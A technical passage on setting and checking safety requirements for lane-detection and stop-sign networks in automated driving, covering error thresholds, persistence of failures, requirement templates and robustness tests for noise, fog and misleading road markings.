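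## Setting the thresholds from the lane-departure hazard

Developers can set numerical limits on sideways error, precision and recall by starting from the lane-departure hazard. They decide how often the car may leave its lane, work out how large and how long an error in the detected markings must be to cause that, and then determine how often the network may make such an error. The US road-safety agency NHTSA analysed a generic lane-centring system and derived five vehicle-level safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements. The University of York case study by Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues derives scores for the network from a single hazard, unintended lane departure.

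### From lane departures to consecutive frames

The car in the case study is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. When centred, it has 0.95 metres on each side. The system must keep the car within the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or fewer than one departure in 100 million hours. This is 100,000 times stricter than the one failure per 1,000 hours that Werling and colleagues give as an example for Level 2.

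Perception gets just under half of that budget. The probability that the error in the car's estimated offset from the lane centre exceeds 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames must be at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The lane tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds, and the detector may go at most 94 frames without a detection. Together, these limits imply a camera running at 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

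This is a good form for a perception requirement because it combines a distance with a duration, but the duration should be in seconds rather than frames. At 30 frames a second, 143 frames last almost 4.8 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 148 metres.

The requirement also doesn't limit the size of the error during those 143 frames. The case study assumes a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If this means sideways acceleration, which seems likely because the speed is constant, a car steering at the limit would cover its 0.95 metres of room in 0.8 seconds, so a large error could take it over the marking after 80 frames. Larger errors need a separate, shorter time limit.

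### From consecutive frames to scores

The case study then sets requirements for the lane-detection component, which cover position errors, false detections, missed markings and long runs of errors. A minimum length of 30 centimetres keeps debris and scraps of paint from counting as markings, and the researchers expect to adjust it after testing. From these they derive four requirements for the model:

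| Score | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.889 |
| Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Mean squared error of correct detections | Below 0.66 m |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that are correct, including true negatives. The reasoning behind its threshold distinguishes two kinds of failure. The first is systematic, meaning that a particular input triggers the failure every time. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues argue that no failure rate can account for systematic failures, so developers must remove them and repeat the safety process whenever validation finds a reproducible failure.

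Other failures persist because successive images look alike. For these, the case study assumes that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and requires the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This requires a failure rate below 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. After weighing this requirement against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", the researchers relax the minimum accuracy to 0.889, which they call a practical lower bound.

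### Checking the error rate

The checks that follow use the case study's numbers but are not part of it. The bound of 0.027 comes out if one multiplies the failure probabilities of all 143 frames:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Solving for p gives 0.027. But each factor should be a probability, and the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames, with the last reaching about 27. If they are capped at 1, the equation gives p = 0.24, a limit nine times looser. The answer is also very sensitive to the growth factor, which is an assumption. Without the cap, a growth factor of 1.04 gives p = 0.053 and one of 1.06 gives p = 0.014.

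The time unit is also a problem. An hour at 100 images a second contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each has a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the perception budget.

An accuracy of 0.889 allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times the bound of 0.027. Relaxing the bound may be reasonable, since a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection and ordinary code can reject impossible lane widths. But the case study does not quantify how much these measures contribute, so an assessor could not confirm that they compensate for the higher error rate.

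The accuracy requirement turns out to have no effect anyway. A network that only just meets the other two, with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, has an accuracy of at least 0.906:

1 / (1/0.910 + 1/0.995 − 1) = 0.906

This value assumes no true negatives, and including them can only raise it. Any network that passes on recall and precision therefore also passes on accuracy. But its error rate can be as high as 0.094, more than three times the 0.027 used, according to the case study, to calculate the recall and precision limits. Whether the network meets 0.027 depends on how many true negatives the developer chooses to count.

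The limit for frames without a detection assumes that frames fail independently of each other, although another step in the derivation treats errors as persistent. The case study allows up to 79.8% of frames to have no detection. If failures are independent, the probability that 94 frames all lack a detection is then 0.798⁹⁴, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Checking the position error

The last model requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 m², it allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed for perception. If the intended limit is a typical error of 0.66 metres, the mean squared error must stay below 0.44 m². Even that limit would let the network use the whole tolerance, leaving none for errors from camera calibration or the tracker.

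Limiting the mean error also doesn't limit the error in single frames. Suppose a 40-second recording contains 4,000 frames, and the network places the lane one metre too far left in 150 consecutive frames and exactly right in the rest. The mean squared error is 0.04 m², far below the limit. But the error exceeds 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames, which the perception requirement forbids.

The case study's stated limits partly explain this. It is a short paper that leaves the full derivations and the treatment of confidence in the numbers to later work, and it derives the four scores for only one slice of the ODD. Its chain of requirements is a useful model for connecting the levels, but developers should not copy its numbers.

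### How persistence decides the answer

A network that works for the first 54 minutes of an hour's drive and fails for the last six has an accuracy of 0.90, which is enough to pass. A network that fails in just as many frames, but in isolated ones spread evenly over the hour, has the same accuracy and also passes. The first network would take the car out of its lane, whereas a tracker would probably hide every failure of the second.

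A simple model shows how much this matters. In it, p is the share of frames that fail, and r is the probability that a failure carries over to the next frame. The probability that a given stretch of 143 frames fails throughout is p × r¹⁴². New runs of failures begin at a rate of p × (1 − r) per frame, so the expected number of runs of at least 143 failed frames in an hour is 360,000 × p × (1 − r) × r¹⁴². The table gives the largest p that meets each target.

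| Carry-over r | Average run | p for 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per stretch | p for 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent frames) | – | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 10 frames | 0.0019 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² |

If errors were independent from frame to frame, a network could be wrong in 86% of frames and still meet the target. With a carry-over of 0.99, it can be wrong in at most one frame in 400 million. A carry-over that high is plausible, since it gives an average error run of 100 frames, or 31 metres of road at this speed, and a tar seam or a worn stretch of paint can easily be that long.

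No test on separate images can establish an error rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the developer has to shorten the runs. Cutting the carry-over from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the permitted error rate about 350-fold. The developer may be able to cut it by retraining on the kinds of road where long runs occur, or by adding a monitor that detects when the markings no longer fit the map or the car's motion.

Simulated driving supports the same conclusion. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) had the open-source driving software Apollo follow another vehicle to a red light. They dropped detections at random, varying the detection rate and the average gap length, and ran each setting at least 30 times. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not reduce them further. Gap length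 mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

Short errors can still cause harm. In another of their scenarios, a pedestrian walked into the road, and the software often lost track of the pedestrian and restarted tracking. It could then no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and it did not brake. A lane tracker that restarts after every gap might similarly lose its estimate of the road's curvature.

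### Measuring persistence

Engineers can estimate carry-over, r, from continuous recordings as the fraction of failing frames that are followed by another failing frame. Suppose a recording contains 400 failing frames in 40 runs. The next frame also fails in 360 cases, so r is 0.9. It would be the same whether every run lasted ten frames or 39 runs lasted one frame and the remaining run lasted 361, but only the second recording would contain a run that breaks the 143-frame limit. The developer should therefore keep the full list of run lengths and examine the longest runs individually.

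One value of r for all driving is also too crude. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a template that connects a crash rate to frame-level error rates by multiplying three quantities: how often a dangerous scenario occurs, how often the harmful sequence of errors occurs within it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. It then splits the second quantity by the conditions that affect perception, and the link between single-frame errors and error sequences may differ for each condition. In the paper's example of a car judging the position of oncoming traffic, errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a reflective car body persist for as long as that car is in view.

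For lane detection, sensor noise would resemble the first case and low sun the second. Suppose 0.1% of frames fail whatever the conditions, and low sun makes up 2% of driving time. With a carry-over of 0.5 in ordinary light, runs of 143 failed frames practically never happen. With a carry-over of 0.99 in low sun, the probability that a given stretch of 143 frames fails throughout is 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.24, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 8,000 times the case study's limit. Almost all the risk comes from that 2% of driving time, and an average over the whole test set would not show it.

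The number of consecutive errors that causes harm depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a stopped car ahead. In that example, the tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

Some derivations also allow for errors that do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines recorded highway traffic with perception data and estimates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can lead to a failure of the vehicle. That would allow a severe perception error rate about five times the vehicle's target failure rate. Lane centring justifies a much smaller allowance because the controller uses the lane markings all the time, whereas a missed car matters only if the vehicle could hit it.

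Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the cleanest derivation of a recall threshold. The example is an aircraft system that must detect "no entry" signs while taxiing. The safety analysis allows a missed sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system processes 12 frames and confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection, so it misses a sign only when at least seven frames have no detection. If frames are independent, the binomial formula gives a maximum miss rate of 0.124 per frame. Pai rounds this down to 0.1, which makes the required recall 0.9.

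Pai acknowledges that video frames are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, though not for verifying it. This argument holds only if the developer also tests the original limit on whole signs. If a network misses one sign in ten, and misses it in all 12 frames, its recall is 0.9, as required, but it fails in 10% of encounters, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai's requirements do include the limit per taxi operation, which is the one that protects the aircraft.

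### A stop-sign detector and a single score

The British standards body BSI published a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 in January 2025. Its author, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives requirements for a network that detects stop signs. The derivation starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and takes into account how many signs the car meets, how many frames show each sign and how far the car needs to stop. It produces three requirements for the component:

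- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a sign that is not there. The wording in the BSI document is hard to parse, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the same example and put the limit at under 1% per frame.
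- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A detector can meet the 95% figure by detecting 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none, although the figure was derived to limit missed signs. The limit on false detections also needs a rule about repetition. At 30 images a second, a 1% false-detection rate per frame produces a false stop sign every 3.3 seconds on average, which is tolerable only if later software waits for several detections before braking.

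*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a better form of requirement. The detector may miss each pedestrian in at most one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Applied to every group of five successive frames, this limit rules out two misses in a row, which an average recall of 80% would allow.

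They also give a reason for each distance. Pedestrian positions must be accurate to within 50 centimetres, as a safety margin. Detection must work at 50 metres because, they say, a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 20 km/h each second needs about that distance to stop. Braking at that rate takes only 25 metres, so the figure is right only if another 1.5 seconds pass before the brakes act. An assessor could raise this at once because the assumptions are written next to the number.

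The BSI example then merges its three component requirements into a single requirement for the model, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Hawkins describes mAP as a composite of recall, precision and localisation accuracy, and says that the developer must justify why the threshold satisfies all three requirements. The document does not give that justification, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could.

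A detector that finds 91% of the signs and makes no false detections has an average precision of about 0.91. It passes, although the first component requirement requires 95%. The score also does not limit false detections at the car's operating threshold.

Position is the hardest to justify, because mAP measures it by the overlap of boxes in the image. With the previous chapter's example camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide appears about 9.4 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the detected box is one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short, the overlap is about 0.80, which counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. But software that estimates distance from the size of the sign would place it almost 10 metres too far away, eight times the permitted error.

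Hawkins asks the developer to show that a detection with too little overlap for the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. For safety, the developer has to show the converse, that every detection outside 1.2 metres also has too little overlap, but the one-pixel error is a counterexample.

York's own *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* warns that a system built around a single measure is likely to meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. It asks for model requirements that refer to the outputs the safety analysis found dangerous, not just to generic performance. Paterson and colleagues likewise write that a single threshold value is rarely enough, and use the mAP requirement as their example.

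For lane detection, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a frame as a failure if the average distance between matched and true lanes exceeds 0.5 metres. It rejects average precision for labelling single frames because that score combines missed markings, false detections, confidence ranking and geometric error. The paper leaves out frames with no matched lanes, but a safety requirement must cover them.

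### A template for the requirement

Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues propose a fixed order for the parts of a component requirement: context, condition, metric, limit, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. The same order works for the model, with two changes. The duration should be in seconds, and the sentence must say what happens when a marking is missing. The template then reads:

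*In [context], whenever [condition], [metric and unit] shall be [limit], with [rule for missing outputs], over [single image or duration], with a failure rate of at most [rate], shown at [confidence].*

A lane-detection network needs at least two such requirements, one for single images and one for runs. The values below are illustrative and continue the example from the first chapter.

| Part | Single images | Runs of images |
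|---|---|---|
| Context | Dry motorway in daylight, up to 120 km/h | The same |
| Condition | Both markings of the car's own lane are present | The same |
| Metric | Sideways error of each marking, up to 40 m ahead | The same |
| Limit | At most 0.15 m | The same |
| Missing marking | Counts as a failure | Counts as a failure |
| Duration | One image | Failures lasting more than 0.3 s |
| Failure rate | 0.5% of images | One run per 2,000 hours |
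| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

The 0.3 seconds is the time the component requirement allows the component to report that it cannot find the lane. The 2,000 hours come from the Level 2 target of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, with half of the allowed failures assigned to perception and the cautious assumption that every such run takes the car out of its lane. The specification should record a derivation like this, including its assumptions, next to each value.

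AMLAS recommends validating the requirements, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The simulated network should only just meet the requirements, and its errors should occur in the worst pattern their wording allows. Such a simulation would have shown that an accuracy of 0.889 permits a six-minute failure.

The developer should also check that the two requirements are compatible. At 30 images a second, a 0.5% failure rate means 540 failing images an hour. The limit on runs of failures then holds only if the probability that a failure carries over to the next image is about 0.22 or less, and on real roads it will probably be higher. In that case the developer has to make the network fail far less often than the first requirement allows, or add a monitor that reports the lost lane within 0.3 seconds.

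## Testing robustness to noise, weather and road appearance

The accuracy requirement for single images allows a 0.5% failure rate on a dry motorway in daylight. Even there, low sun, shadows of crash barriers, tar seams and a dirty windscreen can affect the images. A network can stay below 0.5% overall and still fail in most images with one of these conditions if such images are rare in the test set. A robustness requirement therefore lists the conditions under which the network must still meet the accuracy requirement.

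### From the ODD to a failure level

The developer lists everything in the ODD that can change the image, then simulates each item with a corruption applied to clean test images at several severities. The corruptions don't move the lane markings, so the original labels stay valid. The developer runs the network on the altered images, calculates the same metric as before, and looks for the severity at which the network stops meeting the requirement.

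*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list of "noise factors" for the camera. It draws on an earlier list of thirty factors in five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use (scratches, dirt, knocks), the environment, and the rest of the car, such as a windscreen that distorts the view. It keeps the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and leaves out those that only delay or drop images. A lane-centring developer should add dropped images back, because they lengthen the runs of failures that the second requirement limits.

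Suppose the maker wants to extend the ODD to fog. A common model mixes each pixel's own colour J with the colour of the fog A:

altered pixel = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. On a flat road, the camera's geometry gives d for every image row. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving perception with degraded sensor data, uses three fog levels, with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. The table adds two levels, and its pass rates are illustrative.

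| Visibility | Contrast left at 40 m | Images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 99.8% |
| 300 m | 67% | 99.8% |
| 150 m | 45% | 99.7% |
| 100 m | 30% | 99.6% |
| 75 m | 20% | 98.1% |
| 50 m | 9% | 71% |

The benchmark's three levels would only show that the network passes at 150 metres and fails at 50. The extra levels show that the limit is between 100 and 75 metres. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in object detectors, which handled the first two fog levels but performed much worse at the third.

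The maker could now extend the ODD to a visibility of 100 metres, but the car must then detect when visibility drops below that, which may be harder. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 corruptions at five severities, includes a baseline model that rates how degraded an image is. Its ratings were good for underexposure, with a correlation of 0.77, and moderate for fog and rain. The correlation was only 0.12 for defocus and −0.16 for sensor noise, so a car with that model could not detect when noise had passed the limit.

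### Camera noise

A camera sensor counts electrons released by light. Two effects make the count vary even when the scene doesn't change. Photons arrive at random, which causes shot noise, and the electronics add read noise when they convert the charge to a number. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) gives the usual model for a pixel with true signal y:

measured value ~ Normal(mean y, variance σₛ × y + σᵣ²)

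Only the first term of the variance grows with the light. Both parameters change with the sensor's gain and differ between cameras even at the same gain. Engineers therefore have to calibrate the camera that the car will use, as *Learning Camera-Aware Noise Models* (2020) describes. They can photograph evenly lit grey cards at several brightness levels and plot the variance against the mean. The slope is σₛ and the intercept is σᵣ². *MERIT* (2026) estimates the noise from low-texture parts of ordinary raw images.

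Suppose that in daylight a pixel collects 2,500 electrons from asphalt and 8,000 from white paint, with a read noise of 5 electrons. With the signal counted in electrons, σₛ is 1, so the standard deviation on the paint is √(8,000 + 25), or about 90 electrons. The difference between paint and asphalt is 5,500 electrons, about 61 times the noise. At dusk, with a fiftieth of the light, the pixel collects 50 electrons from asphalt and 160 from paint. The noise on the paint is then about 13.6 electrons, and the difference of 110 electrons is only about eight times the noise.

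Darkening a finished daylight image does not reproduce this, because the noise shrinks along with the signal and the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 61. *RESBev* (2026), a study of multi-camera perception networks, simulates darkness this way. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, instead lowers the exposure and adds the corresponding shot noise, which is closer to what a camera does.

The simplest noise test adds Gaussian noise of one fixed strength to every pixel of the finished image. *SNIC* (2025) criticises this for treating noise as independent of the signal. The test also leaves out the effect of the camera's processing on noise. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) lists demosaicing, denoising, gamma correction and compression as steps that distort the sensor's noise before it reaches the final image. Demosaicing uses neighbouring pixels to fill in the colours that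 each pixel did not measure, so one pixel's error spreads to several. If a network averages over nine pixels, noise that is independent between pixels falls to a third, but noise that all nine share does not fall at all.

The strength of the added noise is often arbitrary too. The weakest noise level in *RESBev* has a standard deviation of 10% of the image's brightness range, or about 25 steps on a scale of 255. In the real images used for *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, the noise left after processing and downsizing was less than half a step. A network that fails the test at 25 steps may still work well on an ordinary day, and passing it doesn't rule out failure on the blotchy noise of a night image.

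A better test adds calibrated noise to raw recordings and then runs the car's own image processing. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) applies noise, blur and sensor damage to raw data. If only processed images are available, the developer can follow *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019). It adds brightness-dependent noise to driving scenes in a linear colour space, where pixel values are proportional to light intensity.

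### What a severity level means

At a minimum, each level of a severity scale should be more severe than the one before. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people from the air, requires a measurable property of the image, such as contrast, to change steadily from level 1 to level 3. Eight of nine corruptions passed this check, which used the same 20 images for each corruption. Rain had no usable measure because its streaks add edges to the image while its haze blurs them.

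Severity levels can be in the right order but poorly spaced. The three darkness levels in *RESBev* multiply brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the third is almost the same as the second. In *CrowdCC*, blur in the distant part of the image worsened the results by 18% at the lightest level and 182% at the highest, while the effect of many other corruptions varied much less between levels. The same level number therefore doesn't represent the same severity across corruptions.

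Testing at fixed severity levels can also leave gaps. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu et al., 2024) measured how much visual information each altered image had lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The five fixed levels of ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark, covered only 33% to 59% of that range, depending on the corruption, and for Gaussian noise they almost entirely missed the milder half. Two networks with nearly equal ImageNet-C scores differed when tested over the whole range.

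None of these scales corresponds to particular real events, and *AegisBench* says so about its own. A safety requirement needs physical units where they exist, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of snow per hour, both of which *MSC-Bench* uses. The developer should then compare some altered images with real ones recorded at the same measured visibility or snowfall.

### Summarising many results

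Testing ten conditions at five severities gives 50 scores, and there are several ways to summarise them. The developer can report the absolute score for each condition, the share of clean performance that the network retains, or the worst score. Liu and colleagues call the retained share the resilience score. For condition i at three severities it is:

RSᵢ = (scoreᵢ₁ + scoreᵢ₂ + scoreᵢ₃) / (3 × clean score)

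The mean resilience score is the average over all conditions. Multiplying it by the clean score gives the mean absolute score. The last column below shows the mean absolute score for the four map-building networks in *MSC-Bench*, which combine cameras with a laser scanner.

| Network | Clean mAP | Mean share retained | Mean mAP when corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIMap | 74.3 | 50.3% | 37.4 |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 55.3% | 36.7 |
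| MapTR | 62.5 | 55.9% | 34.9 |
| MBFusion | 66.1 | 50.8% | 33.6 |

HIMap retains the smallest share of its starting score but has the highest mean score under corruption. It loses more because it starts higher. Neither column separately shows the effect of snow, which reduced all four networks to an mAP between 19 and 24.

A mean pass rate can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose a lane-detection network passes 99.8% of images in each of 15 conditions and 95.5% in low sun. The mean is 99.53%, which meets a 99.5% requirement, although in low sun the network fails nine times as often as the requirement allows. The ratio of the pass rate in rain to the pass rate on clean images can mislead even more, because it can favor the worse network. A network that passes 90% of clean images and 89% in rain retains 98.9% of its performance. A network that passes 99.9% of clean images and 97.9%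 in rain retains only 98.0%, yet it fails far less often in both conditions.

The pass criterion should therefore be the absolute score in the worst condition within the ODD. Each condition needs enough images, because if a developer tests 252 conditions with 100 images each, and the true failure rate is 0.5% in all of them, three or four conditions will show at least 3% failures by chance. Retained shares remain useful for identifying which conditions a network is sensitive to.

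### Misleading road appearance

Noise and fog degrade the whole image, while shadows and tar seams leave it sharp but add lines that look like lane markings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* tests the effect of these misleading lines with LanEvil++, a benchmark of images from 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator. It covers 14 kinds of misleading road appearance at five levels of severity. Seven lane-detection networks were trained on 40,000 clean simulated images and tested on 50,292 images, 14,251 clean and 36,041 altered. The table gives the average fall in performance across the seven networks.

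| Category | Kinds | Altered images | Fall in accuracy | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 10,000 | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 6,441 | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 17,000 | 6.95 | 13.39 |
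| Overall | | 36,041 | 5.27 | 10.49 |

The drops that the paper reports as percentages are in percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 79.99% to 74.72%, a relative drop of 6.6%, and average F1 fell from 62.19% to 51.70%, a relative drop of 16.9%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, slightly more than reflections did, while reflections reduced F1 the most.

The overall figures understate the falls on severe images. Accuracy fell by 2.51 points at level 1 and 19.07 at level 5, while F1 fell by 6.94 and 33.89. The paper reports that the falls grew with severity, so if the five levels had equal weight, the average fall in accuracy would be at least 5.8 points. The actual average is 5.27, so severe images counted for less. The averaging also seems to differ between networks. For LaneFormer and CLRNet it is a plain mean of the four categories, while for the other five, categories with more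 images appear to count for more.

The size of the drop in F1 on altered images is a poor guide to which network is best. UFLD had the smallest drop, 8.08 points, but its F1 was only 31.65% on clean images and 23.57% on altered ones. GANet had the largest drop, 14.61 points, and still scored 68.64% on altered images.

A small extra test combined two kinds of problem in the same scene, with 100 images for each of six pairs of categories. GANet's accuracy fell by 8.9 points on average, compared with 7.5 for single problems, an increase the paper calls moderate. The effect of combining problems varied by pair. Road damage alone reduced accuracy by 4.0 points and traffic obstruction alone by 4.2, while together they reduced it by 8.6, roughly the sum. Shadow and reflection each reduced it by between 9 and 10 points alone, and by 9.2 together. The samples are small, but a developer who tests road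 damage and traffic obstruction only separately could miss half of the combined drop.

The closed-loop runs used OpenPilot in eight of the scenes, two from each category, with five runs per scene and a speed limit of 45 mph. A run counted as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the road-damage scenes, the car exceeded this sideways limit in 92.31% of frames, and tyre marks led it into a wall. Road damage had caused the smallest drops in offline accuracy and F1, so ranking conditions by either metric would have placed tyre marks among the least harmful.

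The 0.285-metre limit is strict, because a 1.8-metre-wide car in the centre of a 3.7-metre lane can move more than three times as far sideways before it touches a marking. The paper compares altered and clean scenes only for LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model. LMDrive exceeded the limit in 77.5% of cases with the misleading features and 11.25% without them.

A small robot steering with the LaneATT network on a model road completed 32 of 40 runs without a collision on the clean course, but 9 of 40 when the course had shadows or simulated road damage. The robot drove at 0.2 metres a second and chose between left, straight and right every half second, so these rates do not apply to cars. The trials do show that the effect also occurs outside simulated images.

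It is less certain how far performance drops in simulation carry over to real roads. A LaneATT network trained only on LanEvil++ images scored 4.6 to 7.4 F1 points lower on three real datasets than one trained on the real images. This gap is about as large as many of the drops in the table, so LanEvil++ is better suited to identifying which road features need testing with real images than to setting a pass mark.

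### Partial operational domains

The developer has to decide how much fog, noise or shadow the network must tolerate. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues divide the operational design domain (ODD) into partial operational domains, subsets that differ in at least one attribute, such as sun or rain. They first derive the accuracy requirements for one subset, then vary one attribute at a time. The network must meet the same requirements in every subset, and together the subsets must cover the whole ODD.

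This differs from the AMLAS guidance, which suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. Combining them has a clear advantage, because good results in sunshine then cannot compensate for poor ones in rain. Experts decide which attributes matter. They would include road surface quality, for example, but might leave out air temperature. The developer records every omitted attribute and adds it if tests show that it affects the network.

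The method does not specify how finely to divide each attribute. If "rain" is a single subset, a network can pass because many of the images show drizzle, even if it fails in every downpour. Finer subsets prevent this but need more data. To show a failure rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence, each subset needs at least 598 independent images with no failures, since 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is about 0.05.

### The BSI table and its haze test

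Hawkins sets explicit ranges in the BSI example. The stop-sign detector must keep its mAP of at least 0.90 over all of the following:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

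For lane detection, the last two rows would become hidden and worn markings, and the developer would have to add shadows, tar seams and old markings. The car may also reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network, and then switch to a safe state. The network does not need to handle rejected images, but the system must tolerate how often images are rejected.

Fog is especially difficult for the sensor in the example, so the detector must find stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test adds artificial haze to images and uses DeepCert, a tool that combines testing with formal proofs. The chosen network maintains an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

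It isn't clear how much fog that is, because the example does not relate 0.5 to the table's low, medium and high, or to what a driver can see. If haze of 0.5 means an even mix of image and fog colour, it halves the contrast at every distance. In the fog formula above, the contrast of a sign 80 metres away halves when visibility is about 350 metres, but that of a sign 10 metres away halves only when visibility is 43 metres. The result therefore cannot support the comparison with a human driver until someone measures drivers on the same images and converts the haze level to a visibility.

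### Limits based on what people can see

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed in 2020 to take the limits from human vision. If a change to the image makes no difference to a person, it should make none to the network. Their method has three steps:

1. Identify changes that people cope with, and state for each output whether it should stay the same or change in a known way. For lane detection, noise should leave the markings where they are, and shifting the image by 20 pixels should shift them by 20 pixels.
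2. Express each change as a formula with adjustable parameters.
3. Search for the largest parameter values that people still tolerate, with an automatic measure of image quality standing in for human viewers.

In one example, Gaussian noise on a street image counted as invisible up to a variance of 0.067, according to an image quality measure. The output of the object detector YOLOv4 already changed at a variance of 0.001, where it misclassified a sign as a traffic light. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a variance of 0.067 corresponds to a standard deviation of 66 on a 0–255 scale. Anyone would notice noise that strong, so the invisibility limit was probably far too high.

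In a follow-up study, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people altered images for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. For each of eight types of change, they measured how much visual information could be lost before human accuracy dropped, using the same scale from 0 to 1. The limit was 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour shifts. Within these limits, a network's accuracy must be no lower than on the original images.

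Their statistical check is stricter than this sounds. It requires:

average fall + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, accuracy fell by 0.0045 with a standard error of 0.0061. This makes the left side of the requirement 0.0145, so the network failed. With the same standard error, a network whose accuracy did not fall at all would also fail, because the left side would be 0.010. To pass, it would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. A usable requirement needs to allow a small fall and also set a minimum absolute score, because a network that is poor on clean images can pass a test that only compares its accuracy with and without noise.

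The limits do not transfer to other images or tasks. The limit for frost was 0.84 on one image collection and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. Recognising a car is also easier than placing a line within 0.15 metres. A lane-detection developer would therefore have to ask people to draw the markings on altered images and find the severity at which the drawn lines move too far.

Networks and people also find different changes difficult. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with 7,718 participants, people coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but most networks came closer to human performance on uniform noise. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of any corruption. The method covers only changes to pixels across the image, and the 2020 paper leaves open how to handle shadows that cover part of an object. This excludes some of the most damaging conditions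 for lane detection in LanEvil++.

Human limits are still a useful check on the other two methods. If the network fails at a fog level where a driver can still follow the markings, the driver may not expect the failure.

### Reducing the number of combinations

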